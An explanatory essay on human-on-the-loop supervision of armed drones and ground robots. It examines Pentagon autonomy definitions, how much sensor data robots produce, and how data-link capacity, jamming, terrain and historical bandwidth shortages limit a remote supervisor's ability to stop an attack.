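# Human-on-the-loop control of military robots and the limits of the data link

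## What human-on-the-loop control is and why it depends on a data link

In human-on-the-loop control, a robot acts by itself while a human supervisor watches and can step in to stop or change what it does. On the battlefield, the supervisor is usually far from the robot. All her information about its surroundings and all her commands to it must travel over a data link, which is a two-way radio, satellite or cable connection.

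Suppose an armed drone is searching a road 40 kilometres from its supervisor. Its onboard detector, the software that finds and labels objects in the camera image, marks a vehicle under trees as an enemy rocket launcher. The drone proposes to attack and will reach the vehicle in about a minute. The vehicle may be a launcher or a timber lorry with a long load, and the supervisor has to decide whether to stop the attack using whatever has come over the link so far.

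### One vehicle, four kinds of control

Under teleoperation, a person flies the drone herself rather than judging a machine's proposals. She watches live video, steers, spots the target vehicle and fires. Most uninhabited vehicles worked roughly this way when the defence analyst Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, predicted a move to mission-level command, with one person directing several machines. That move is far from complete. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes today's drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats as dependent on a continuous link to an operator, and most of them as useless once jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. The paper argues for more autonomy and generalises broadly (it also calls automatic target recognition and navigation aids routine in Ukraine), but teleoperated machines do depend on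 the link, because the operator cannot control them without it.

Under human-in-the-loop control, the drone flies and finds the vehicle by itself. It then sends the supervisor a review request, a message showing the proposed attack and the evidence for it. The drone circles until she approves, so the lorry driver is not killed if she does nothing.

Under human-on-the-loop control, the drone can send the same message, but it also begins its attack run and strikes if she does nothing. She needs the same evidence to judge the target in both cases. The two kinds of control differ in what happens when she is slow or undecided, or when her answer never gets through.

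In unsupervised operation, the drone strikes and nobody can intervene. Such weapons predate the current debate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself, and the Russian V2U, a munition that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. It is unclear how autonomous the V2U is. CSIS calls it "fully autonomous" but says in the same passage that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

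One machine can run under several of these arrangements. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which is human-in-the-loop control. The software settings and the unit's orders determine which arrangement applies, and an armed force can change both between missions.

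### The Pentagon's definition

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". Its nearest term to "human-on-the-loop" is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", a type of autonomous weapon system designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive's definitions do not use the word "loop".

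The phrase about unacceptable damage puts a time limit into the definition, since an operator who can intervene only after the strike does not meet it. The directive gives no figure for that limit, and none for how much the operator must be able to see. It asks for an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status. And there is an awkward corner in the wording. The glossary lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, while the definition promises an ability to intervene even in a failure. A supervisor at the far end of a jammed link has no such ability, whatever the designers intended. (The directive does require a system that cannot stay within its operators' intentions to break off or ask for further input.)

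The closest official category to human-in-the-loop control is the semi-autonomous weapon system, which is meant to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The match is rough, as Just Security notes, because a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose the target before launch, even if nobody can reach the missile afterwards. Just Security also describes a hypothetical swarm that a brigade launches against a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. A person was in the loop at launch, but the information behind that decision is now out of date, and it is uncertain whether the approval still applies to the scattered tanks.

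These categories determine whether a weapon needs the Pentagon's special senior review. If the drone over the road waits for approval to attack, and has no mode intended for attacking without it, it is semi-autonomous and does not need the review. If it can attack unless an operator stops it, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the requirement for urgent military need. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that use force against equipment. These weapons defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles, so a drone that searches for launchers along a road is not exempt.

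The 2023 text replaced a first version from November 2012 and remained in force through 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that tasks the Pentagon with rewriting the 2023 text, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. CSIS reports that the memorandum requires an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, so a newer text may since have replaced the 2023 wording.

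### Where the loop comes from

The "loop" in human-on-the-loop control was originally an engineering concept. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, used the term supervisory control for systems in which people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop with the task. In a drone, this loop runs from the sensors to the onboard computer, then to the motors and control surfaces, and back to the sensors as the drone's movement changes what they register. It repeats many times a second without help from the ground. The supervisor is part of a second, slower loop around the first, in which the drone sends reports down to her and she sends instructions back up.

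Supervision therefore tolerates a poor link better than teleoperation does. A remote pilot is part of the inner loop, so with a delay of a second she corrects for a gust that has already passed, and her correction can make matters worse. Under supervision, the drone's onboard systems handle the urgent work of staying in the air, so a delay only slows the supervisor in giving orders and learning their results. But whether to attack the vehicle is also an urgent decision, and if the supervisor is to have a say in it, it has to go through the slow loop between her and the drone.

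The metaphor is now often used in ways far removed from the diagram. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that talk of humans in or on "the loop" now hides what the human can do. They distinguish control loops from information loops. In a control loop, information flows from the sensors and instructions flow back to the machine. In an information loop, a person only hears what is going on, as when a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop" about a project and expects no action in return. "Humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, is their name for using such language to make a system sound safer than anyone has shown it to be.

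Their main target is AI that supports decisions in fields such as health care and finance, where they see no return path and hence no loop. They grant that robots are different, since remote human supervision has always been part of robot design, and they reproduce a drawing by Sheridan and colleagues as an example of a real human in a real loop. Their criticism therefore does not apply directly to military robots, but it is still relevant because a robot's return path is a radio link, which can fail. When the link drops, the loop is gone, even though the supervisor still has the same job title. If reports still reach her but her commands no longer reach the drone, she is only in an information loop.

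Official language in Washington is loose in the same way. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", although the directive defines weapons that engage targets with no further operator input and sets out a process for approving them. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and the doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". "Monitoring" could mean either a supervisor with a working stop button or a person looking at a screen.

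Even a supervisor with a complete loop may not improve the outcome. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people combined with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. I would treat this only as a warning, since a supervisor who can veto a strike has a narrower job than someone who shares every decision with a machine. Still, a good link is necessary for supervision but does not guarantee that it works.

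### What a link can carry, and how late

A link's data rate is the number of bits (ones and zeros) it sends each second. A thousand bits per second is 1 kb/s, a million is 1 Mb/s and a billion is 1 Gb/s. Bandwidth here means the highest data rate that the link can carry. Radio engineers often use the same word for the width of the slice of radio spectrum that a signal occupies, measured in hertz. That width is called channel width here.

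The two are connected. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a channel of width *W*, with signal power *S* and noise power *N*, has a maximum error-free data rate of

*C* = *W* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

A channel 1 megahertz wide can carry at most 4 Mb/s if the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise. If a jammer raises the noise until it equals the signal, the maximum falls to 1 Mb/s. Distance also lowers the maximum, by weakening the signal. Real radios achieve less than the maximum, and users of the channel share that lower rate.

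Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its appearance on the supervisor's screen, or between the supervisor's command and its execution. Part of it is travel time. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a message relayed through it arrives roughly a quarter of a second late, even if the link carries many megabits per second. Processing on board and waiting behind other traffic add more delay. Sending a message also takes time equal to its size divided by the data rate, so a low data rate especially delays large messages. Scharre rightly includes reliability, along with bandwidth and latency, in his account of what connects a swarm to its controllers, because a fast link is of little use for stopping an attack if it drops out at the wrong moment.

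### A short command and a long picture

The link carries very different amounts of data in its two directions. A stop command has to identify the drone, the action and the engagement, give the time, and include proof that it comes from the real supervisor. A plausible format would use 32 bits for the drone's address, 8 for the command, 32 for the engagement number, 32 for the time and 128 for an authentication code, for a total of 232 bits. Doubling that to protect against transmission errors gives 464 bits, which a slow radio link of 10 kb/s sends in about a twentieth of a second.

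The operator's evidence might be a colour picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, which at 24 bits per pixel contains about 50 million bits. Compressing it by a factor of 20 leaves 2.5 million bits, still more than 5,000 times the size of the stop command. Sending the compressed picture over the same 10 kb/s link takes a little over four minutes. One picture may not be enough to identify the vehicle if trees cover the part that distinguishes a launcher from a lorry.

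A short text can't replace the picture, because it would contain only the detector's conclusion, which the supervisor is supposed to check. The drone could send the label "rocket launcher", a confidence score and a map position, and these would also fit into a few hundred bits. But with no other information, the supervisor could only trust every label, which would make her presence pointless, or stop every attack, which would make the drone useless. Human-in-the-loop control has the same problem, since an approval is as short as a stop command but the supervisor still needs the picture to decide whether to give it.

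The supervisor can have a real say over the drone only if she receives enough evidence to judge the proposed attack, and receives it early enough to decide and get a command back within the review window. This window runs from the review request to the last moment at which an intervention can still take effect. For the vehicle under the trees, it lasts about a minute at most. A 10 kb/s link could carry the stop command more than a thousand times in that window, but it would deliver the picture about three minutes after the strike.

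## How much data a robot's sensors produce

The picture that reached the supervisor three minutes too late was a single frame, and a video camera takes about thirty frames a second. Three numbers determine a camera's output:

data rate = pixels per frame × bits per pixel × frames per second.

A high-definition colour camera with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second produces about 1.5 Gb/s before compression. In the minute the drone takes to reach the vehicle under the trees, such a camera produces about 90 billion bits. A 10 kb/s link would need more than three months to send them.

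The 24 bits per pixel in the formula stand for three colours at 8 bits each. Most colour camera chips measure only one colour at each pixel, and software then estimates the other two from the neighbouring pixels. Before that step, the same camera produces about 0.5 Gb/s. Correct figures for one camera can therefore differ by a factor of three, depending on whether they describe the data before or after the software fills in the missing colours.

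### A ground robot with several sensors

A similar multiplication gives the amount of data other sensors produce. A thermal camera records heat radiation instead of visible light, usually with fewer pixels. A lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes, so the calculation counts distance measurements instead of pixels. A radar samples returning radio waves. A hypothetical ground robot might carry all of these. The sensor sizes below are assumptions, chosen to resemble commercially available equipment, and a real robot's could easily be half or twice as large.

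| Sensor | Calculation | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four colour cameras | 4 × 1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 24 bits × 30 per second | 5,972 Mb/s |
| One thermal camera | 640 × 512 pixels × 16 bits × 30 per second | 157 Mb/s |
| One lidar | 128 beams × 1,024 directions × 64 bits × 10 turns per second | 84 Mb/s |
| One radar | 4 receivers × 128 pulses × 256 samples × 16 bits × 20 per second | 42 Mb/s |
| Total | | 6,255 Mb/s |

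The colour cameras produce about 95% of the total. A second lidar would hardly change the total, but cameras with four times as many pixels would raise it to about 24 Gb/s. The radar's share depends heavily on whether one measures its data before or after processing. If the robot's computer turns the echoes into a list of 100 objects, at 128 bits each, and updates the list 20 times a second, the list takes up about a quarter of a megabit per second, less than a hundredth of the raw echoes.

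The wiring inside a robot can handle 6 Gb/s. *Solutions for Scalable Situational Awareness in Remote Autonomous Systems*, by Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues, lists several dedicated links that robots use for sensor data, including gigabit multimedia serial link, which supports up to 6 Gb/s. One such cable could just carry the output of all four colour cameras. The data rate becomes a problem when the robot has to send the data by radio.

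### Sensed, stored, transmitted and looked at

People use "the robot's data" for at least four quantities. Data sensed is what the sensors produce, as in the table. Data stored is what the robot keeps on its own drives, data transmitted is what it sends over the link, and data looked at is the part that a person examines. Confusing one with another can make a figure wrong by a factor of several hundred.

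A civilian robot shows how large the gap can be, because its builders published the rate of every stream. Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition*, describe a two-armed robot that a person operates through a virtual-reality headset. Its two main cameras take pictures of 2,472 by 2,178 pixels, 46 times a second. At 24 bits per pixel that is about 11.9 Gb/s. The robot sends it, after compression, as 14.7 Mb/s, roughly one part in 800. (If one counts 8 bits per pixel, as the chip may record it, the ratio is still about 270.)

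The operator sees only part of what arrives, because the cameras cover about 160 degrees and her headset shows the part she turns her head toward. This was enough for delicate work. In the 2022 final, an operator the team had trained for at most 45 minutes finished all ten tasks in under six minutes, including unscrewing a bolt with a power drill and picking out a rough stone by touch.

The robot's streams to the operator total 33.6 Mb/s, counting duplicates once. A quarter of that is force and position feedback from the arms, whose control loop runs 1,000 times a second. This robot was teleoperated, and a supervised robot could leave out the arm feedback because it runs that loop itself. The robot used Wi-Fi in an arena without jamming, so the total indicates how little data a person can work with, but not whether a battlefield link could deliver it.

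The hypothetical ground robot would fill about 2.8 terabytes of storage an hour if it kept everything uncompressed, which is a large but feasible amount. An investigator can go through the drives after the robot returns, but a supervisor with a minute to decide can use only the data the robot sends.

Better radios cannot remove the limit on the last of the four quantities. *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR* (Baghal, 2016), a US Air Force officer's research paper, reports that drones in Iraq and Afghanistan produced 24 years of video in 2009, equivalent to 24 feeds running continuously for a year. One person watching it for 2,000 working hours a year would need about 105 years. The paper also cites a forecast that the footage would grow thirtyfold by 2011, to the equivalent of 720 continuous feeds. The Air Force was planning for only 65 simultaneous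 patrols at the time, so the forecast makes sense only if one aircraft sends many video feeds at once.

### ARGUS-IS, the extreme case

ARGUS-IS (Autonomous Real-time Ground Ubiquitous Surveillance-Imaging System) was an American project to build a camera that could film a whole town from one aircraft in enough detail to follow people and vehicles. *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas* describes a design in which four sets of optics each feed a mosaic of 92 image chips. The 368 chips have five megapixels each, or about 1.8 billion pixels in all.

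The sensor has so many pixels because its designers wanted each one to cover 15 centimetres on the ground. At that scale, one square kilometre takes more than 44 million pixels. Dividing the sensor's total pixel count by that number gives a field of view of about 41 square kilometres. Silicon Chip's *The Amazing ARGUS-IS Surveillance System* gives a later figure of around 100 square kilometres. With the same number of pixels, each one would then have to cover about 23 centimetres, so the image would be less detailed.

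The aircraft processes every pixel on board. Sixteen bundles of optical fibre carry the raw data to 16 processing modules, each of which handles 23 chips. The modules even out the brightness, fill in the missing colours and fit the pictures together. The link to the ground has a raw rate of 274 Mb/s, part of which normally goes to error correction and other overhead. At 12 frames a second and 24 bits per pixel, the whole sensor would produce about 518 Gb/s, roughly 1,900 times the link's raw rate.

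So the aircraft sends windows. A user on the ground marks a place on a map, and the airborne computer cuts out a video of 640 by 480 pixels and sends that. It can also keep a window on a moving target. The designers promise at least 65 colour windows at 12 frames a second:

65 × 640 × 480 × 12 ≈ 240 million pixels per second.

At the same frame rate, the sensor captures 21.6 billion pixels per second (1.8 billion × 12), so the windows hold about 1.1% of the captured pixels. At full detail, each window shows a patch of ground 96 metres by 72, and all 65 together cover less than half a square kilometre.

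The designers' article gives 12 frames a second for the windows but no frame rate for the whole sensor, so that figure comes from other sources. Silicon Chip gives up to 12 for the full array. A programme description in sUAS News' *Autonomous Real-time Ground Ubiquitous Surveillance* gives 15, and more than 27 billion pixels per second. It also says that the windows run at the sensor's frame rate, in which case the rate cancels out and the windows' share of the sensor's output is still 1.1%. If the sensor runs at 15 and the windows at 12, the share is 0.9%, so it is roughly 1% either way.

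Even that 1% is too much for the link without compression. The 65 windows come to 5.8 Gb/s, about 21 times the link's raw rate, and only three would fit. The designers therefore compress the windows and let users trade the number of windows against their size, frame rate and sharpness. They write that the amount of imagery that reaches the ground depends mainly on the available bandwidth.

ARGUS-IS also searches the other 99% of the scene, using a second function that looks for moving objects the size of a vehicle across the entire field of view. It sends an image chip of each, which is a small picture cut out around the object. According to the military-electronics association AFCEA, the onboard system can track thousands of moving targets at once. But the function only detects things that move, so a rocket launcher parked under trees would yield no image chip. If no user had placed a window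 there, nobody on the ground would see it.

Anyone looking for it later could find it only if it had been stored. According to sUAS News, the ground station records what comes down the link. Neither that account nor the designers' article mentions a recorder on the aircraft. Storing the full uncompressed output would take more than 230 terabytes an hour.

If each person watched one window, 65 windows would occupy 65 people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Multi-Aperture Sparse Imager Video System*, a page about a similar wide-area camera, says that the volume and complexity of such imagery can keep analysts from producing timely assessments. A faster link would make that problem worse by delivering more imagery.

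ARGUS-IS is a useful example because its designers published both how much data its sensor produces and how much its data link can carry, which armed forces rarely do for drones in regular service. However, the system is old (its builder, BAE Systems, declared the first test flight a success in February 2010) and was never typical.

### What ordinary military drones send

Predator and its larger successor Reaper, the best-known American drones of the 2000s and 2010s, send far less data than ARGUS-IS. Both are armed aircraft with a camera turret under the nose. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) lists their sensors and the radio bands they use for a direct link when the ground station is in line of sight and a satellite link when it is not. Its entries on the individual aircraft give no data rates.

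Those figures have to come from less official sources. *Drone, Inc*, by CorpWatch, a campaign group critical of the drone industry, puts video from the older MTS-A camera turret at 1 to 3 Mb/s, and video from the sharper MTS-B, which the Pentagon roadmap lists for Reaper, at 3 to 10 Mb/s. These are transmitted rates, in the same range as the 14.7 Mb/s from the Bonn robot's cameras.

StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2015) gives very different figures, saying that Global Hawk, a large unarmed reconnaissance drone that flies at around 60,000 feet, needs 500 Mb/s and Predator about half as much. Predator's figure of about 250 Mb/s is implausibly high for one compressed video feed. It is close to the 221 Mb/s that a 640 by 480 pixel camera produces at 30 frames a second without compression, so it may describe data sensed rather than data transmitted. StrategyPage does not explain where the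 figure comes from.

The Global Hawk figures need more sorting, because they measure different things:

- The 500 Mb/s from StrategyPage is a statement of need. StrategyPage's *Space* (2020) repeats it five years later in almost the same words, which adds no independent support.
- Defense One's *Why the Military Needs Commercial Satellite Technology* (2013) says that one aircraft requires "hundreds of megabits per second". This is also a requirement, in an article about how satellites fall short of it.
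- Paone (2010), an Air Force public affairs writer, reports on a new radio signal format that should let aircraft of this class move hundreds of megabits of sensor data per second by satellite. This was a development goal, for equipment that industry had yet to build.
- A Slashdot user, parallel_prankster, in *Almost 1 In 3 US Warplanes Is a Drone*, gives 500 *megabytes* per second and credits the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems*. That would be 4 Gb/s, eight times the usual figure. The likeliest explanation is that someone confused bits with bytes.

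None of these figures measures the rate at which a Global Hawk sent data on a mission. The actual rate was probably lower, at least by satellite. Via Satellite (2011) quotes an official who says that drones sent their sensor data almost exclusively over one satellite band, mostly on leased commercial capacity, and that the size of the lease limited the rate.

The area that Global Hawk surveys provides another check on the 500 Mb/s figure. According to the Pentagon roadmap, the aircraft was designed to cover up to 40,000 square nautical miles a day, or about 1.6 square kilometres every second. At 8 bits per pixel, that produces 13 Mb/s before compression if the pixels are one metre wide, and about 140 Mb/s if they are 30 centimetres wide. The survey alone would produce 500 Mb/s only if the pixels were about 16 centimetres wide, nearly as fine as those of ARGUS-IS. The aircraft also carries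 a radar, and later versions carry equipment for intercepting signals, so 500 Mb/s could make sense as a peak for all the sensors together. It looks much too high as a typical transmitted rate.

### From one robot to a fleet

A fleet's total data rate is the number of robots times the average rate per robot, and in practice the rate per robot has grown faster than the number of robots. Baghal describes a 2010 Air Force plan to go from 45 drone patrols a day to 65, an increase of 44%, while the required data rate was expected to rise by 600%. Taken literally, that is seven times the original rate, so each patrol would need nearly five times as much data as before. Baghal attributes this mostly to better sensors, such as high-definition video and city-wide cameras.

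Sharper pictures produce much more data because they need more pixels both across and down. An upgrade to Gorgon Stare, one of those city-wide systems, was supposed to cover four times the area at twice the resolution. If twice the resolution means pixels half as wide, each square metre needs four times as many pixels, and the whole picture needs 16 times as many.

Swarms increase the number of robots producing data. Jagarlamudi and colleagues cite a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which up to 250 air and ground vehicles would support one mission in a city. If each carried the sensors of the hypothetical ground robot, the swarm's sensors would produce about 1.6 million Mb/s. If each sent a single modest video feed of 3 Mb/s, the swarm would transmit 750 Mb/s, nearly three times the raw rate of the ARGUS-IS link. The vehicles in that programme also share information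 with one another. This would take more than 62,000 feeds if each vehicle sent a separate one to each of the others, or 250 if each broadcast a single feed to all the others at once.

Even if all 250 feeds arrived, a single supervisor who divided her time equally among them would see each one for about 14 seconds an hour.

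## What a military link can carry

Even one of those 250 feeds can reach a supervisor only if the link can carry it. A radio link can carry at most Shannon's limit, *C* = *W* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *W* is the channel width and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal to noise at the receiver. Because of the logarithm, extra signal power brings diminishing returns. Once the signal is much stronger than the noise, doubling its power adds only about one bit per second for each hertz of channel width.

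Engineers usually give the ratio *S*/*N* in decibels (dB), where each 10 dB stands for a factor of ten. At 20 dB the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, and a channel 1 MHz wide can carry at most 6.7 Mb/s. At 0 dB the signal and noise are equally strong, and the limit is 1 Mb/s. At −10 dB the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, yet the channel can still carry up to 0.14 Mb/s.

Distance weakens the signal because radio waves spread out as they travel. In free space, doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power, a loss of 6 dB. Suppose a drone's signal arrives at 20 dB when the drone is 10 km away:

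| Distance | Signal-to-noise ratio | Limit for a 1 MHz channel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 20 dB | 6.7 Mb/s |
| 20 km | 14 dB | 4.7 Mb/s |
| 40 km | 8 dB | 2.9 Mb/s |
| 80 km | 2 dB | 1.4 Mb/s |
| 160 km | −4 dB | 0.5 Mb/s |

The link could carry a 3 Mb/s video feed at 20 km but would fall just short at 40 km. The first doubling of the distance reduces the data rate by less than a third, and the last reduces it by about two thirds.

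A stronger transmitter helps a weak link proportionally much more than a good one. Ten times the power raises a link's signal-to-noise ratio from −10 dB to 0 dB and multiplies its data-rate limit by about seven. The same increase takes the limit of a 20 dB link from 6.7 to about 10 Mb/s, a factor of 1.5.

### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the link's channel. Its power *J* adds to the existing noise *N*, so the ratio in Shannon's formula becomes *S*/(*N* + *J*). A jammer whose noise arrives ten times as strong as the signal cuts the capacity of a 20 dB link from 6.7 to about 0.14 Mb/s.

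The effect of jamming depends on how strong the noise is at the receiver compared with the signal, and a two-way link has a receiver at each end. Suppose the drone over the road is 40 km from its supervisor and 4 km from a jammer. If the jammer and the supervisor's transmitter have the same power and the same kind of antenna, the noise reaches the drone 100 times as strong as her commands. The drone's video goes to a receiver some 40 km from the jammer and perhaps hidden from it by the ground. The supervisor could then see the attack clearly but be unable to stop it. A jammer close to her own antenna would instead blank her screen while her commands still got through.

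Short commands are much harder to jam than video. At −20 dB, a 1 MHz channel can in theory still carry about 14 kb/s, enough to deliver the 464-bit stop command in a thirtieth of a second. A real radio gets near that rate only if it is designed to, for instance by spreading each bit across the whole channel. Even at 14 kb/s, one compressed picture of 2.5 million bits takes about three minutes to send, which is too slow for video.

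Other defences include antennas that listen in only one direction and radios that hop between frequencies. Ashish Parikh argues in Military Embedded Systems' *From single-band fragility to adaptive spectrum control* (2026) that a radio confined to one band cannot escape a jammer that fills that band. He wants radios to detect interference and change bands by themselves, since conditions can change in less than a second, too fast for a human operator to retune. Parikh is co-chief executive of Doodle Labs, which makes military radios, and he offers no measurements. His point about operators is still plausible, and it means that a supervisor may depend on automation even to keep her link to the robot.

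### Terrain, sharing and exposure

Radio links that carry video generally need a clear path between the antennas, and the curve of the Earth eventually blocks it. A common rule of thumb for the radio horizon is

distance in km ≈ 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With the supervisor's antenna on a 4-metre mast, a drone at 100 metres is in view out to about 49 km. A ground robot with its antenna 1 metre up is in view only to about 12 km, and that is over perfectly flat ground. Hills, buildings and wet leaves shorten the distance further.

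At a range of 40 km, the drone has to stay above about 60 metres to keep its direct link. If its attack run takes it lower, it loses the link in the last seconds before the strike, even without jamming.

Sharing a channel also lowers the data rate. If ten robots take turns on one channel, each gets a tenth of its data rate. According to the Pentagon roadmap cited in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Pickup and Sullivan, 2006), a statement to Congress from its audit office, a shortage of frequencies often limited uncrewed flights to one aircraft at a time, although the equipment could handle several. Many of the aircraft could not switch to another band without costly modifications.

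More transmitter power would extend the link's range and help it resist jamming, but it drains batteries and makes the sender easier to find. In free space, ten times the power lets an enemy receiver pick up the signal from about three times as far away. A supervisor near the front who is located this way can come under artillery fire. During the invasion of Iraq, units ran short of batteries and worried about their "electronic footprint", according to the US Congressional Budget Office's *The Army's Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2003).

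Users get much lower data rates than manufacturers quote. In the same study, the Army's standard vehicle radio was rated at 16 kb/s but delivered about 1.7 kb/s of useful data between two points. A newer data radio was rated at 288 kb/s and delivered 30 kb/s. Error correction, repeated transmissions, encryption, frequency hopping and network management used much of the remaining capacity, and some radios also divided their capacity among several channels.

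### Links compared

The data rates and latencies below are rough values for equipment that a drone or small robot could carry. Latency is one-way and leaves out the time the robot needs to compress its video.

| Link | Data rate | Latency | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | 10 kb/s to tens of Mb/s | Under 0.05 s | To the radio horizon | Jamming and terrain |
| Relay or mesh | Hundreds of kb/s to several Mb/s | Grows with each relay, up to a second or more | Hundreds of km | Loss of a relay |
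| Cellular (4G) | 1 to 20 Mb/s | 0.02 to 0.1 s | Wherever there is coverage | The network's owner can switch it off |
| Geostationary satellite | 1 to tens of Mb/s | At least 0.25 s | About a third of the Earth | Delay and large antennas |
| Low-orbit satellite | 5 to 40 Mb/s | 0.02 to 0.1 s | Most of the Earth, if the provider allows it | Dependence on the provider |
| Optical fibre | 100 Mb/s to several Gb/s | Under 0.001 s | 25 to 50 km | Cable length and breakage |
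| Underwater acoustic | 0.1 to tens of kb/s | 0.7 s per km | A few km, or more at very low rates | Low data rate and delay |

A relay that receives and retransmits on one channel cannot do both at once, so it roughly halves the data rate. In a mesh network, every robot can also relay messages for the others, and that traffic competes with its own.

Low-orbit satellites fly a few hundred kilometres up, so their signals avoid most of the geostationary delay. But each one passes quickly out of view, and the provider needs thousands of them to serve many users without gaps. TechRadar's *'Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away'* describes flight demonstrations for the US Army in which SpaceX's Starlink, the best-known such network, carried commands to a self-flying Airbus helicopter. Onboard software handled the navigation, and a safety pilot sat in the cabin. Commanding an aircraft that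 navigates itself needs a much less capable link than steering it by video.

Under water, radio waves fade within metres, so an uncrewed submarine without a cable has to use sound. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second. If the submarine is 5 km away, a command takes more than three seconds to arrive, and the confirmation takes as long to come back. At 10 kb/s, a good rate for an acoustic modem over that distance, the compressed picture again takes more than four minutes to send.

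### Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq

During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, American forces flew two Predators at a time from Bosnia and two Hunters, a smaller type of drone, from Macedonia. *Will Bandwidth be the Major Limiting Factor of Future Air Operations?*, an article by Klausner, a US Air Force officer, reports that each drone needed 6 Mb/s to distribute its video, so the four together needed 24 Mb/s. In the Gulf War of 1991, military satellites had supplied 68 Mb/s, three quarters of the theatre's capacity, so the total was about 91 Mb/s. The four drones over Kosovo needed about a quarter of that.

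The network could barely handle the traffic, and technicians cut off lower-priority users while the Predators were in the air. The link to a base in California was unreliable throughout the campaign. Klausner also reports that coordinators had to keep 44,000 frequencies from interfering with one another.

The article quotes the head of the Pentagon's communications agency as saying that a force one tenth the size of the Gulf War's was using eight times as much commercial satellite capacity in Afghanistan, or 80 times as much per person. It also quotes a claim that Global Hawk consumed five times the capacity of the whole US military in the Gulf War. That would be about 450 Mb/s, which is close to StrategyPage's 500 Mb/s and just as doubtful as a measure of what one aircraft actually sent.

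By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the agency claimed 3 Gb/s of satellite capacity for the theatre, 84% of it commercial. Buying commercial capacity met the need for bandwidth but created other problems. Baghal cites 50 documented cases of interference with satellites the US military was using, over 16 months of the Iraq war. Commercial satellites had no protection against jamming, and orders for capacity took 79 days on average. Predator video was also sent unencrypted because encryption slowed the link, and people in Iraq and Afghanistan watched it with $26 software.

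Little of the satellite capacity reached small units on the ground. CBO compared what the Army's radios could deliver to operations officers with what those officers needed at the busiest moments:

| Level of command | Supply (kb/s) | Peak demand (kb/s) | Demand ÷ supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | 2,550 | 3,000–10,000 | 1.2–3.9 |
| Division | 533 | 2,500–4,000 | 4.7–7.5 |
| Brigade, to higher levels | 533 | 800–1,300 | 1.5–2.4 |
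| Brigade, to lower levels | 37 | 800–1,300 | 22–35 |
| Battalion | 37 | 500–750 | 14–20 |
| Company | 15 | 30–100 | 2.0–6.7 |
| Platoon | 15 | 10–30 | 0.7–2.0 |
| Squad or vehicle | 1.7 | 3–10 | 1.8–5.9 |

Available bandwidth fell sharply below the brigade because battalions in this structure had no satellite terminals. At 37 kb/s, the compressed picture of the vehicle under the trees would take 68 seconds to send, slightly longer than the minute available. At a squad's 1.7 kb/s, it would take almost 25 minutes.

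The supply figures assume ideal conditions, with every radio in range and fully used. The demand figures are rougher, because CBO had data for only three levels of command and assumed that demand changes by a factor of three from one level to the next. The big gap at brigade and battalion does not depend on that assumption, because CBO had data for both.

Most of the shortage came from traffic other than drone video. At division level, CBO estimated video from drones and similar sensors at 100 to 300 kb/s, compared with 1,000 for video conferences and 1,400 for telephone calls. The video a supervisor relied on would have had to compete for bandwidth with headquarters' calls and conferences. CBO therefore proposed measures that included dropping the video conferences and sending each drone's video to a single centre instead of passing it around the command structure.

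In a company-level field test in 1999, fewer than 60% of messages got through once traffic reached the level of heavy operations. The position reports that arrived took four minutes on average. In larger exercises, soldiers stopped using the digital system and went back to voice radio. In Iraq in 2003, units managed with e-mail and chat rooms, whose short messages travelled by commercial satellite.

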